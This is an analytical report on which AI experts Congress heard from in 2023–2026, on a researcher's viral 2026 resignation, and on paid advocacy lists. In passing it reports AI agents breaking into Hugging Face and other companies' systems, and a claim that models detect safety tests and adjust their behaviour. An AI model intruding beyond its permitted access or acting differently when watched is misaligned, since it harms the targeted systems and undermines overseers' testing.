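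## The experts Congress chose to hear, 2023 to 2026

A congressional committee can find out what experts think about AI by inviting a few to testify. This is quicker than a survey or an assessment report, but people can easily treat a few witnesses as representative of all experts. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) describes "AI experts in the US" as strongly concerned about catastrophic outcomes and quotes Dario Amodei's and Yoshua Bengio's 2023 Senate testimony. Many American experts may well be that worried, but testimony from two witnesses picked by senators can't show it, and Bengio works in Montreal.

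### Who picks the witnesses

Members and staff suggest names, but the committee's chair decides who testifies, as Ban, Park and You explain in *How Are Politicians Informed?*. The minority party has a right to call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing. Senate minorities rarely invoke this right formally, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings*. Committees generally try to hear a range of views but may invite only people who hold a particular view.

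Ban and colleagues compiled records of 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018 and sorted the 755,540 witnesses by the kind of organisation they came from. Federal officials made up 25%. Companies, trade associations and farm groups together made up 17%, twice the share from universities and think tanks (8.5%).

Committees chose witnesses according to the purpose of the hearing. When they had no bill before them, they called relatively more researchers, officials and companies. When they were considering a bill, they called more unions, trade associations and membership groups, which could tell legislators how voters and interest groups would react. Legislators therefore tend to hear from researchers early, before there is a specific proposal for them to assess.

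Party politics also affects who gets invited. When the president's party did not control the House, the share of officials among witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points and the share of researchers rose by two points, an increase of about a fifth. Some researchers may therefore be invited partly because the chair doesn't want to hear from the president's staff.

In 1995 the new Republican majority abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science. In the two House committees that had used the office most, the share of witnesses from universities and think tanks then fell by at least 24% compared with other committees. This is surprising, because the committees could have made up for the loss by calling more outside scientists. Ban and colleagues think the committees had lost the people who knew which scientists to call. That explanation is plausible, but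 the size of the effect is uncertain because there were only two such committees and staff were cut across the House at the same time.

Members of Congress may not want to learn from the experts they invite. *Scientists in Congress* (Ban, Park and You) reports that members of both parties grandstand more when they question researchers, particularly on polarised issues, and that Republicans do so more than Democrats.

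### The hearings and forums of 2023

The Senate Judiciary Committee's technology panel held its first two AI oversight hearings in May and July 2023. The House science committee held one in between. In September, Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, began a series of nine private "AI Insight Forums".

| Event, 2023 | Companies and investors | Universities and think tanks | Civil society and unions |
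|---|---|---|---|
| Senate hearing, May | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| House hearing, June | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Senate hearing, July | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| First Insight Forum, September | at least 10 | at least 1 | at least 5 |

In May 2023 senators heard Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus. Altman had recently charmed lawmakers at a private dinner. Sarah West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which wants tougher rules for the industry, thought the friendly hearing showed how well such dinners work (AI Now Institute's *Congress is racing to regulate AI*). But the hearing was public, so anyone could see that Altman and Marcus wanted a new agency to oversee AI and Montgomery did not.

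The July witnesses, Amodei, Bengio and Stuart Russell, had all signed the statement on extinction risk two months earlier. They were well qualified to explain the danger, but the panel included no researcher who thought it was exaggerated and could tell senators why.

The House hearing in June gave a different impression, partly because the chair, Frank Lucas, asked a different question. According to Hendrix (2023), *Transcript*, he wanted to know how Congress could support innovation "so that it advances our national interest". One of the five witnesses was a partner at the investment firm Lux Capital, and another ran Hugging Face, whose latest funding round Lux had led. Lucas mentioned this when he introduced them, so members knew that the two shared a financial interest. The hearing did cover safety. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, recommended tests before companies release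 large models, and compulsory reporting of the largest training runs. But someone who watched only one of the two hearings would have come away thinking that experts worry mainly about competition (June) or catastrophe (July).

Republican chairs later made similar choices. For a House hearing in May 2025, the majority's witnesses included people from the US Chamber of Commerce and the free-market R Street Institute, who both warned that regulation could stifle innovation. R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation* mentions one witness for the Democrats, who defended state AI laws.

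Schumer's first forum had about two dozen guests, including Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who was also invited, complained beforehand that academics and civil society were badly under-represented. She suspected that officials wrongly thought these groups knew less about the technology, according to The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* (2023). Civil-rights and union leaders did attend the forum, but none appeared at the three hearings.

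Reporters and the public could not watch. Schumer told the press afterwards that he had asked everyone whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, and that every hand had gone up. This is weaker evidence of consensus than it sounds, because "a role" could mean anything from a voluntary standard to a licence for every large model, and guests had to answer in front of senators and their own competitors. Schumer's office later published written statements from participants, which show what each of them wanted to say but not who objected to whom or how anyone answered a difficult question.

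A 2024 report by Schumer's bipartisan working group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and putting safeguards around it, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Two years later Senator John Hickenlooper said there was "a perception that we haven't done anything".

### Sanders's guests and Johnson's executives

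On 16 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a private one-hour briefing for senators from both parties. He had invited Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In a letter to colleagues, Sanders promised "some of the leading experts in the world" on the "extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity", and cited the viral resignation of an Anthropic researcher the week before (Curi, 2026, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*).

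The letter stated its conclusion before the experts had spoken, and they were unlikely to dispute it. Common Dreams' *Sanders Sets Briefing on 'Extraordinary Dangers' Posed by Breakneck AI Development* summarises what they had already said in public. Hinton puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within three decades at 10–20%. Tegmark's institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Cotra wrote in 2022 that unchecked development would probably lead to an AI takeover.

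Sanders had used the same approach in April, when he livestreamed a panel with Tegmark and three other researchers. All four agreed that warnings like Hinton's 10–20% were not overstated, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). In the latest AI Impacts survey, 51% of answers put the risk of extinction or something comparably bad at 10% or more. Four respondents drawn at random would all be in that group about 7% of the time (0.51⁴). The panelists' view was therefore common, but they were unanimous mostly because of who was invited.

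Cotra's presence is the easiest to defend. She had examined the Hugging Face incident herself, so she could tell senators what the agents did. Those facts don't depend on how worried she is about AI in general, so even senators who rejected her forecasts could have learned from her.

House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN on 13 September that an emergency session to regulate AI would mean losing the race to China, and he proposed that Congress sit down with top AI executives instead (The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*). He also spoke of a "partnership" with the companies (Gold and Wu, 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*).

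Executives know things that outsiders don't, such as how their unreleased models behave and what safeguards they have in place. None of the biggest AI companies had anyone scheduled to speak at Sanders's briefing (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). But a meeting with executives alone would leave nobody to check their claims. For example, Congress would hear about what went wrong at Hugging Face from OpenAI, whose own agents were involved.

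Johnson's guests might not have reassured him either. The day before Johnson's interview, Amodei had urged companies to slow down, and Altman and Musk had agreed within hours. The executives were less united about legislation. Gold and Wu found that OpenAI was the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic was sceptical. Democrats and safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry regulate itself.

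Neither list included researchers who think superintelligence is far off, such as Yann LeCun, or economists and others who study how the technology spreads. The most useful meeting would probably have brought together a sceptic, an OpenAI engineer and Cotra, so that senators could see which facts all three accepted.

### What "a lot of the researchers" expect

Hinton also said that his colleagues' predictions for superintelligence used to be 30 or 50 years, then came down to 10 or 20, and that now "a lot of the researchers are saying only a few years". NDTV Profit (2026) relays the remark from NBC News in its article about the briefing, but doesn't make clear whether he said it to the senators or to reporters. If the briefing had been a public hearing, anyone could check the transcript.

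The published surveys support the trend Hinton described, but not "only a few years" as the typical view. In the AI Impacts surveys, the expected date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the latest one. The 2042 date was about 16 years away when he spoke, which fits his "maybe 10 years, maybe 20 years" much better. The 2023 survey's combined forecast gave only a 10% chance of such machines by 2027.

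His defenders could reasonably reply that the survey was out of date, since respondents had filled it in 21 months earlier and AI had improved a great deal since then. Between October 2023 and December 2024, the expected date moved five years closer. If it had kept moving at that rate, by September 2026 it would have been around 2034 or 2035. That is still eight years away, although opinion may have moved faster after the events of that summer.

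The survey's definition is also demanding, because "every task" includes physical work such as plumbing and surgery. Hinton didn't define superintelligence. If he meant AI that beats all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, as in the 2025 statement calling for a ban, it wouldn't need to do physical work and could arrive years earlier. A survey that asked directly about that kind of AI might well produce an earlier date.

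Past forecasts have also been too cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI specialists gave an 8.6% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025. Legislators therefore have good reason to prepare for AI that arrives sooner than the median researcher expects. But these forecasts don't support Hinton's claim, because he was reporting what researchers say. If researchers have been underestimating progress, superintelligence may be only a few years away even though most of them don't say so.

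"A lot" is also almost impossible to refute. The team at University College London identified about 165,000 people who had written AI papers. If 5% of them expected superintelligence within a few years, that would be more than 8,000 researchers, which is a lot, even though 95% would disagree. Hinton also talks to people at the leading companies, where the view may be much more common. The AI Impacts survey probably under-represents them, and no published survey gives a figure for them.

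Twelve days after the briefing, he and 21 co-authors published a paper on the intelligence explosion that used more careful wording, attributing the prospect of fully automated AI research within a few years to "some experts". That is a different milestone, but he could have used similar wording with the senators. He could accurately have told them that researchers' timelines had shortened sharply, that the latest large survey pointed to the early 2040s for machines that do everything better than people, that such surveys had underestimated the pace of progress before, and that some experts, including him if he thinks so, expect superintelligence within a few years. This would still have been alarming, and a sceptical senator couldn't have dismissed it by looking up the survey.

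Hinton also told lawmakers that they had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act. He offered this as his own judgment, so the surveys can't show whether he reported it correctly. A senator could have asked him what would become impossible after that year, and why.

### What Congress did next

Congress passed no AI safety law that autumn. The House had four legislative days left before its members went home to campaign, and *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the November elections as "essentially shut". Tegmark told Fox News Digital after the briefing that lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). He is not a neutral judge of his own briefing, but *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) also found members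 more willing to regulate.

They had plenty of proposals to choose from:

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| "Kill switch" bill | Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Developers of the most powerful systems must be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down |
| Superintelligence ban | Senator Sanders (independent) and Representative Greg Casar (Democrat) | Bans superintelligence and pauses advanced AI development |
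| FRONTIER Act, as reworked in November | Representative Lori Trahan (Democrat) | More incident reporting, and audits when AI helps to build new AI; overrides only weaker state laws |

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, also planned a kill switch bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill, Sanders's bill or a safety bill from Senator Josh Hawley. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

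The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members from both parties then formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to use its contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened and advise Congress. It would be asking experts about a particular event, as Sanders did with Cotra, and experts can answer such questions more reliably than questions about 2040.

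By 4 December there was still no clear consensus on what a final law should contain, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Members hadn't settled whether federal rules should override state laws, and President Trump, who could veto any bill, had repeatedly said little regulation was needed. Trahan's Republican co-author had not signed on to her changes to the FRONTIER Act.

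Some members didn't believe the warnings. A senior Democrat on one House committee told Axios that the researcher who had resigned was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility (Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). More signatures or another frightening briefing might backfire with this lawmaker.

Much of the disagreement was about what to do. Johnson argued that regulating in a hurry would hand the lead to China, which can be a reason to hold back even for someone who thinks AI is dangerous. Moran wrote that "we need AI to flourish", yet he sponsored the kill switch bill with Lieu, one of the House's most vocal supporters of regulation. They could agree that people should be able to turn a system off without agreeing on the probability of extinction. Sanders wanted far more than either of them.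 Better evidence about what experts believe would not settle these differences, because experts on AI have no special authority on how much risk a country should accept to stay ahead of China.

In December, Sanders was still appealing to expert opinion, telling the Senate that "many of the most knowledgeable people in the world" say we cannot control AI. The UN panel's finding that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking gives some support to this claim, but not to the permanent ban he was arguing for, since the panel proposed no such ban.

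Hickenlooper proposed a select committee to bring the Senate's work on AI together, but Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, said that taking the issue away from existing committees "makes no sense", WFTV reports. In the House, some incoming Democratic chairs lobbied against a similar panel to protect their jurisdiction. The senior Democrat who dismissed the resignation liked the idea, because it would be "a waste" for their own staff to learn so much about AI when another committee could do the work.

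A select committee would let one chair choose many of the experts Congress hears on AI. If that chair hired technical staff, they could do some of what the Office of Technology Assessment used to do, such as finding researchers who disagree and working out before the hearing which of their claims a committee could check.

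## A researcher's viral resignation in September 2026

When Bernie Sanders invited senators to a private AI briefing in September 2026, his letter cited Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who had just left Anthropic. Coxon had written on X that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. The post eventually got more than 170 million views. People argued about whether somebody had organised its spread, whether AI company staff believe what Coxon said they do, and whether that belief is correct. Many treated an answer to one of these questions as if it settled the others.

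### From a post to Congress

Coxon posted his thread on Tuesday 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from vast amounts of text, images and code. RadarOnline's *AI Could 'Kill Us All' by 2030, Whistleblower Warns* (2026) quotes much of the thread. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press, and that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

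Three well-known advocates of AI regulation reposted the resignation announcement within 15 minutes, according to *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) on the conservative news site Townhall: Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The blogger Althouse (2026) pointed out in *I’m real and these are my real beliefs* that Sanders and several leading Democrats boosted it too. The Associated Press reporter Huamani (2026) wrote in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

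Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that by the morning of 9 September, Evan Hubinger had replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger leads the company's alignment science team, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* lists others who supported Coxon that week. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that AI developers do believe their technology could cause extinction. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI testing centre, warned of a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term".

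At a defence conference on Thursday 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, rejected the warning. He said it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop", and that the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could reduce the harm.

Politicians of both parties had already responded. RadarOnline counted Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, among those who took the warning seriously on 9 September. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of the post. Representative Lori Trahan used the resignation to promote her FRONTIER Act. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, wanted Anthropic to pause its stock market flotation until somebody could investigate the whistleblower's claims. Sanders then sent his letter to senators in time for the briefing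 on 16 September.

### Whether anyone organised the spread

Critics on the right soon accused Coxon of being a plant, sent to scare lawmakers into regulating the industry. The Washington Post, in an article that Althouse quotes, said they had "little evidence". Althouse took the title of her post from Coxon's reply, "I'm real and these are my real beliefs."

At least twice, Coxon denied having organised help. When the Fox News host Bret Baier asked on 9 September whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", he answered "Not at all". He also told the Post that he hadn't worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it. Althouse noticed that this second denial didn't rule out help from individuals, or help after the post. But the wording she examined was the reporter's paraphrase, so it's a poor guide to what Coxon was trying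 to avoid saying.

The strongest evidence that Coxon had outside help came on 24 September from Pirate Wires, a publication that covers Silicon Valley. According to Asianet Newsable's summary, Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm called DEY. Ideas + Influence had been working with Coxon on media appearances. The firm has also represented or advised several people and groups known for their alarm about AI.

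| Reported help | What the report rests on | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Three advocates reposted within 15 minutes | Townhall's account of activity on X | That anyone had asked them to |
| About ten people in a group chat helped to amplify the post | RedState's account of what Coxon told the Washington Post | Who they were, and what he asked them to do |
| DEY. tried to book him an interview for 9 September | Pirate Wires: one email and two unnamed people | Who hired or paid the firm, and whether it started before the post |
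| DEY. booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews at the same time | Pirate Wires: one unnamed person | What the firm knew about Coxon's plans |

The group chat is the least certain item in one respect, because RedState, a partisan site, reports it second-hand. According to RedState, Coxon said the chat happened after the post, but the site doesn't quote him. RedState also states as fact that DEY. booked Soares in advance, while Pirate Wires' own announcement attributes that claim to a single source. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a forum post, reproduces the announcement.

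If DEY. was booking interviews with Coxon's knowledge on 9 September, his answer to Baier, "Not at all", was at best incomplete. He may have thought Baier was asking whether anyone had put him up to resigning. His statement to the Post is consistent with the email, which was sent the day after the post. The claim about Soares matters more, because a firm that had arranged interviews to coincide with the resignation must have known about it beforehand. Neither Coxon nor DEY. responded to Pirate Wires' request for comment.

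Townhall points out that Coxon had arranged an exclusive feature in the Wall Street Journal. He said in an interview that he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, who quickly amplified his statements (Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*). His preparation, and the help he had from people who wanted his statements to spread, is far from proof that someone invented his views or paid him to express them.

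Townhall also mentions a $20,000 scholarship that Coxon received in 2022 from Good Ventures, a foundation of the billionaire Dustin Moskovitz, who funds advocacy for AI regulation and has invested in Anthropic. The scholarship is relevant, but it's weak evidence that anybody was directing Coxon four years later. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have started to vest. Townhall repeats a claim, based on dating a photograph, that he had been there for less than two months. On either account, he gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which he also criticised.

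Another reason to doubt that the warning was marketing for Anthropic is that the company was about to sell shares to the public, and the post led a presidential adviser to call for the sale to stop.

Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* disputes the conspiracy theories, arguing that no fake grassroots campaign could get 100 million views in a day, because otherwise the AI industry would have bought itself a better image. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone manufactured the whole response. If ten people in a group chat each had 100,000 followers, and every follower saw the post, that would produce a million views, or about 0.6% of the total.

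But even ten early reposts may put a post in front of the people who make it famous. A post can therefore have both organised help and genuine public interest, and nobody outside X has the data to say how far this one would have spread without the help.

### What AI company staff believe

Coxon's main claim was about other people's opinions. "The people building AI" could mean the chief scientists, everyone who trains models, or every employee. "Could kill us all" is equally vague, since it fits the view of a researcher who puts the risk at 1% as well as one who puts it at 70%. Coxon also wrote in his thread that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which is hard to reconcile with a broad reading in which they earnestly believe that everyone may soon die.

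Hubinger's 10% estimate supports part of the claim. He wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". But his estimate covers the ten years to 2036, whereas Coxon's deadline was the end of this decade. If the risk were spread evenly over those ten years, it would be only about 4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger may not think it is spread evenly, so his figure neither confirms nor contradicts Coxon's date. Some news reports confused the two time frames. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı*, from Turkey, attributes to Coxon himself the statement that AI staff expect the danger within ten years.

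According to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, Hubinger's estimate assumes no stronger regulation and no coordinated slowdown between the companies. The same article says that Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% on that assumption. Legislators who quote these estimates as unconditional forecasts omit the assumption about regulation, which is the part relevant to their work.

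Most of the staff who spoke up work on safety. Hubinger and Marks do, as does Julie Steele of OpenAI, who said in a personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down. Joe Benton, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", had left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August. People choose safety work partly because they are worried, and staff who thought the warning was silly had little reason to contradict their colleagues during a public row. But Coxon says senior people hide their fears in public. If he's right, public statements would understate the worry.

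Coxon's background gives some support to the view that concern extends beyond safety teams. He worked on pretraining, and Will DePue, a former colleague at OpenAI, called him a "normal researcher" with typical concerns. But Coxon had read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a well-known book on how AI could escape human control, while at school, so he knew the argument before he worked in AI.

The July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", contained no probability of extinction for signatories to endorse. The AI Impacts surveys collected estimates of that probability, but from published researchers, many of whom work elsewhere.

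An anonymous survey of the companies' staff would answer the question much better. An outside organisation could draw a random sample from each staff list and ask those selected how probable they think it is that AI will cause human extinction by the end of 2030, and by 2036. It would report the answers separately for people who train models, people who work on safety and people in sales. If the sample at a company were 400 people and nearly all of them answered, the share who put the risk at 10% or more would be accurate to within about five percentage points. The survey would also test Marks's claim that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

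Nobody in the dispute produced such a survey. The statements from Hubinger and the others are good evidence that some well-placed people at Anthropic and OpenAI, including the head of one of the most relevant teams, hold the belief, but they don't show how common it is.

### Whether they are right

Whether DEY. planned every detail of the announcement or Coxon acted alone does not affect how dangerous AI is. Proof of an organised campaign would be a reason to check Coxon's factual claims more carefully and to stop treating the reaction as spontaneous, but it would not show that the warning was false.

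A legislator would learn more from a staff survey, but it wouldn't settle the question either. Employees see unreleased models, so their opinion deserves some weight. But they also read the same internal reports, talk to each other and work for companies that may prefer to hire people who expect AI to be very powerful. If senior staff are more worried than junior staff, they may know more, or the companies may promote people who take the idea seriously. A commenter on Althouse's blog recalls a student in the early 1970s whose game-playing program made a winning move he couldn't explain. It scared him so badly that he deleted the program and changed fields. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates that developers can be sincerely frightened of a program that turns out to be harmless.

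The same commenter lists earlier warnings of disaster and observes that humanity is still here. That is a reason for caution about predictions of doom, but it is only weak evidence against an estimate like Hubinger's. If one person puts the risk over a decade at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%, they expect a safe decade with probabilities of 90% and 99.9%. A safe decade would therefore favour the second estimate by a ratio of only about 1.1 to 1. Waiting is unlikely to show legislators who was right, because a safe decade is the likely outcome under both estimates.

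Legislators have to look at the reasons each side gives. Gary Marcus, who had supported California's 2024 AI safety bill, told Business Insider that he saw cyberattacks and disinformation as serious risks but knew of no realistic scenario in which AI would kill all humans. Hubinger could answer him by describing one. Michael's "doom loop" gives a senator much less to examine. Michael also had a stake, since the Pentagon was in court with Anthropic over limits on the military use of the company's models.

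Coxon's evidence was mostly about where the industry is heading. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but he feared that pressure to move fast could make teams skip steps. He rejects the word "whistleblower" because, in his view, he only said in public what researchers say in private. Sacks's demand for an investigation of his claims is rather odd, because Coxon hadn't alleged any hidden wrongdoing.

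Two claims made that week can be checked. Coxon said that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them and take this into account in their answers. If so, a model could pass a safety test and still behave badly in use, which would matter to any law that relies on such tests. Hubinger said that Anthropic has no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. A committee could ask the company for its plan, and the answer would be more useful than another estimate of the probability of extinction.

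### How one voice comes to sound like many

A senator who followed the story that week might have seen Coxon's claim four times, in his post, a newspaper article about it, Cruz's reaction and then Sanders's letter.

People are bad at making this correction. Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion from Its Familiarity*, found that when one member of a group repeats an opinion, listeners come to think that more of the group holds it, because the opinion has become familiar. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, found that several reports drawing on one source persuaded people about as well as several reports with independent sources. Neither team studied legislators, who have staff to trace a claim back to its origin, though those staff also see claims repeated in the news.

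The Next Web, RedState, Free Press Journal and Fortune all repeated an estimate that Hubinger had written on X, so a reader who saw all four might think the figure was better established than it was. Only Free Press Journal mentioned his condition about regulation. The case against Coxon had the same weakness. Asianet Newsable, RedState and the forum post all relied on Pirate Wires for their accounts of the communications firm, and Pirate Wires relied on two unnamed people and an email.

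Copying can also be sensible for each person who does it. In the Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) explains the viral post partly as an information cascade, in which people copy others because the crowd seems to know more than they do.

Many people in a cascade can agree on the basis of very little information. Suppose people decide in turn whether a warning is justified. Each has a private hunch that is right 70% of the time and can see what everyone before them decided. The first two decide that the warning is justified. The third has a hunch that it isn't, but she reasonably goes along with the first two, and everyone after her does the same, whatever their own hunch. If the warning was equally likely to be true or false at the start, two matching hunches make it about 84% likely to be true (0.49 out of 0.49 + 0.09). The probability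 is still 84% after 100,000 more people agree, because their decisions don't reveal their private hunches. If 101 people had judged separately, their majority would almost certainly have been right.

Real users of X are less uniform than those in the example, and many share a post because it frightens them or to mock it. But the example shows how a huge response can involve very little independent judgment. Lichtenberg also describes Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's related idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because it keeps appearing. He stresses that either kind of cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one.

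### What a view count measures

A view is one display of a post on a screen, so one person can produce several, and scrolling past without reading also counts. Lichtenberg, who is otherwise careful about what reach can prove, turns "views" into "over 100 million accounts", and the Associated Press wrote of "people", but a view count doesn't show how many accounts or people saw the post. Viewers didn't necessarily agree with it, either. RadarOnline quotes replies from users who asked how AI could kill anyone without a body, or who thought a pause would give China the lead.

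View counts are an even worse measure of a warning's credibility. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", which got roughly a million views in two days. Coxon's post has had about 28 times as many views as Leike's, but Coxon was less senior, had only just moved from pretraining to safety research, and did not have correspondingly stronger evidence.

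Lichtenberg thinks the timing explains most of the difference. By September the public had turned against data centres. In one poll, 64% said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. AI agents had also broken into real companies' systems over the summer. His explanation is plausible but hard to test, because it concerns a single viral post. If he's right, some people who shared the warning about extinction may have been angry mainly about electricity prices.

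A legislator can reasonably infer from 170 million views that the warning got an extraordinary amount of attention and that constituents may ask about it. The view count doesn't show how many constituents or researchers believe the warning, or what either group would want in a bill. She could learn what her constituents think far more easily from a poll than from X.

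## Paid supporter lists, influencers and election money

Critics suspected that somebody had paid to spread Jacob Coxon's warning, but they never produced a record of a payment. Records are much easier to find for the two networks that spent more than $100 million on AI politics before the November 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Both networks run super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Each also works with a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors.

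Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm had told Parliament that AI models were no longer opaque, each gave Leading the Future $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors.

### Half a million names

In February 2026 Build American AI, the non-profit tied to Leading the Future, announced it had signed up more than 500,000 "grassroots advocates". It said it built the list through online petitions and digital outreach, and that supporters were calling and writing to Congress, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026).

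Much of that outreach was advertising. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* used Google and Meta data to show that the group's sign-up advertisements had 10 to 12 million views by the beginning of March and cost $500,000 to $600,000. If the advertisements produced all 500,000 names on the list, each name cost $1.00 to $1.20. Leading the Future's leaders were by then claiming nearly a million names, which would roughly halve the cost per name.

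Federal election records show that Build American AI received $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of 2025. The public doesn't know who else funded Build American AI, or whether any AI company did.

The advertisements asked people for their contact details to help the US AI industry "beat China" and keep AI "innovation and jobs here at home". Few Americans would object to either aim. Several attacked "state-by-state AI rules", which is close to what the group wants, but one said only that "Congress must act now". A parent worried about chatbots could have signed that one hoping for stricter rules.

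In January, the group's director, Nathan Leamer, had signed a coalition letter from Gardner, Chilson and colleagues (2026) urging Congress to support temporary federal preemption, meaning that federal law would override state AI laws for a time. People who gave their email address in support of beating China hadn't necessarily agreed to this more specific request.

Like a signed statement, the list leaves out people who disagree. There were 10 to 12 million views and 500,000 names, so at least 95% of views didn't lead to a sign-up. If the names were spread evenly over the 435 House districts, each district would have about 1,150 of them among roughly 760,000 residents. A member could ask the group for the names in her district and have her staff phone 50 of them to ask whether they want Congress to override their state's AI laws. She would learn more from their answers than from the national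 total.

Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First, called the list "vaporware". But he is a rival, and Transformer accepts that many of the names seem to belong to real people. Campaigns of all kinds recruit supporters through advertisements, and someone who clicks on one may sincerely support the campaign. The problem is the word "grassroots", which suggests that the supporters organised themselves.

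### What such a list is for

Build American AI seems to be copying the cryptocurrency industry. Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, created Stand With Crypto, which gave candidates letter grades and set up local chapters whose members wrote to Congress. The group also made at least four lobbying visits to the Capitol. Coinbase was a major donor to Fairshake, the super PAC that made crypto the biggest industry spender in the 2024 general election.

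The super PAC could threaten politicians with millions of dollars of hostile advertising. The list gave them a more respectable reason to vote the industry's way, because they could say they were listening to "crypto voters". Transformer argues that the list also made the press more cautious. Reporters had evidence that few people voted on crypto, but they had to mention Stand With Crypto's numbers as evidence to the contrary.

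Axios reports that the crypto industry said it had mobilised 52 million people in 2023. That is about a fifth of American adults, and it is very unlikely that so many of them lobbied anyone about crypto.

### Influencers with a script

Build American AI also paid influencers to promote its message. WIRED first reported this in 2026, and The Insider, a Russian news site, summarises its findings. In the first stage of the campaign, lifestyle influencers praised American innovation. One of them, with 1.4 million Instagram followers, labelled her post of 1 April as an advertisement but didn't name the advertiser. The Insider later found that the post had a new line saying she was proud to work with Build American AI.

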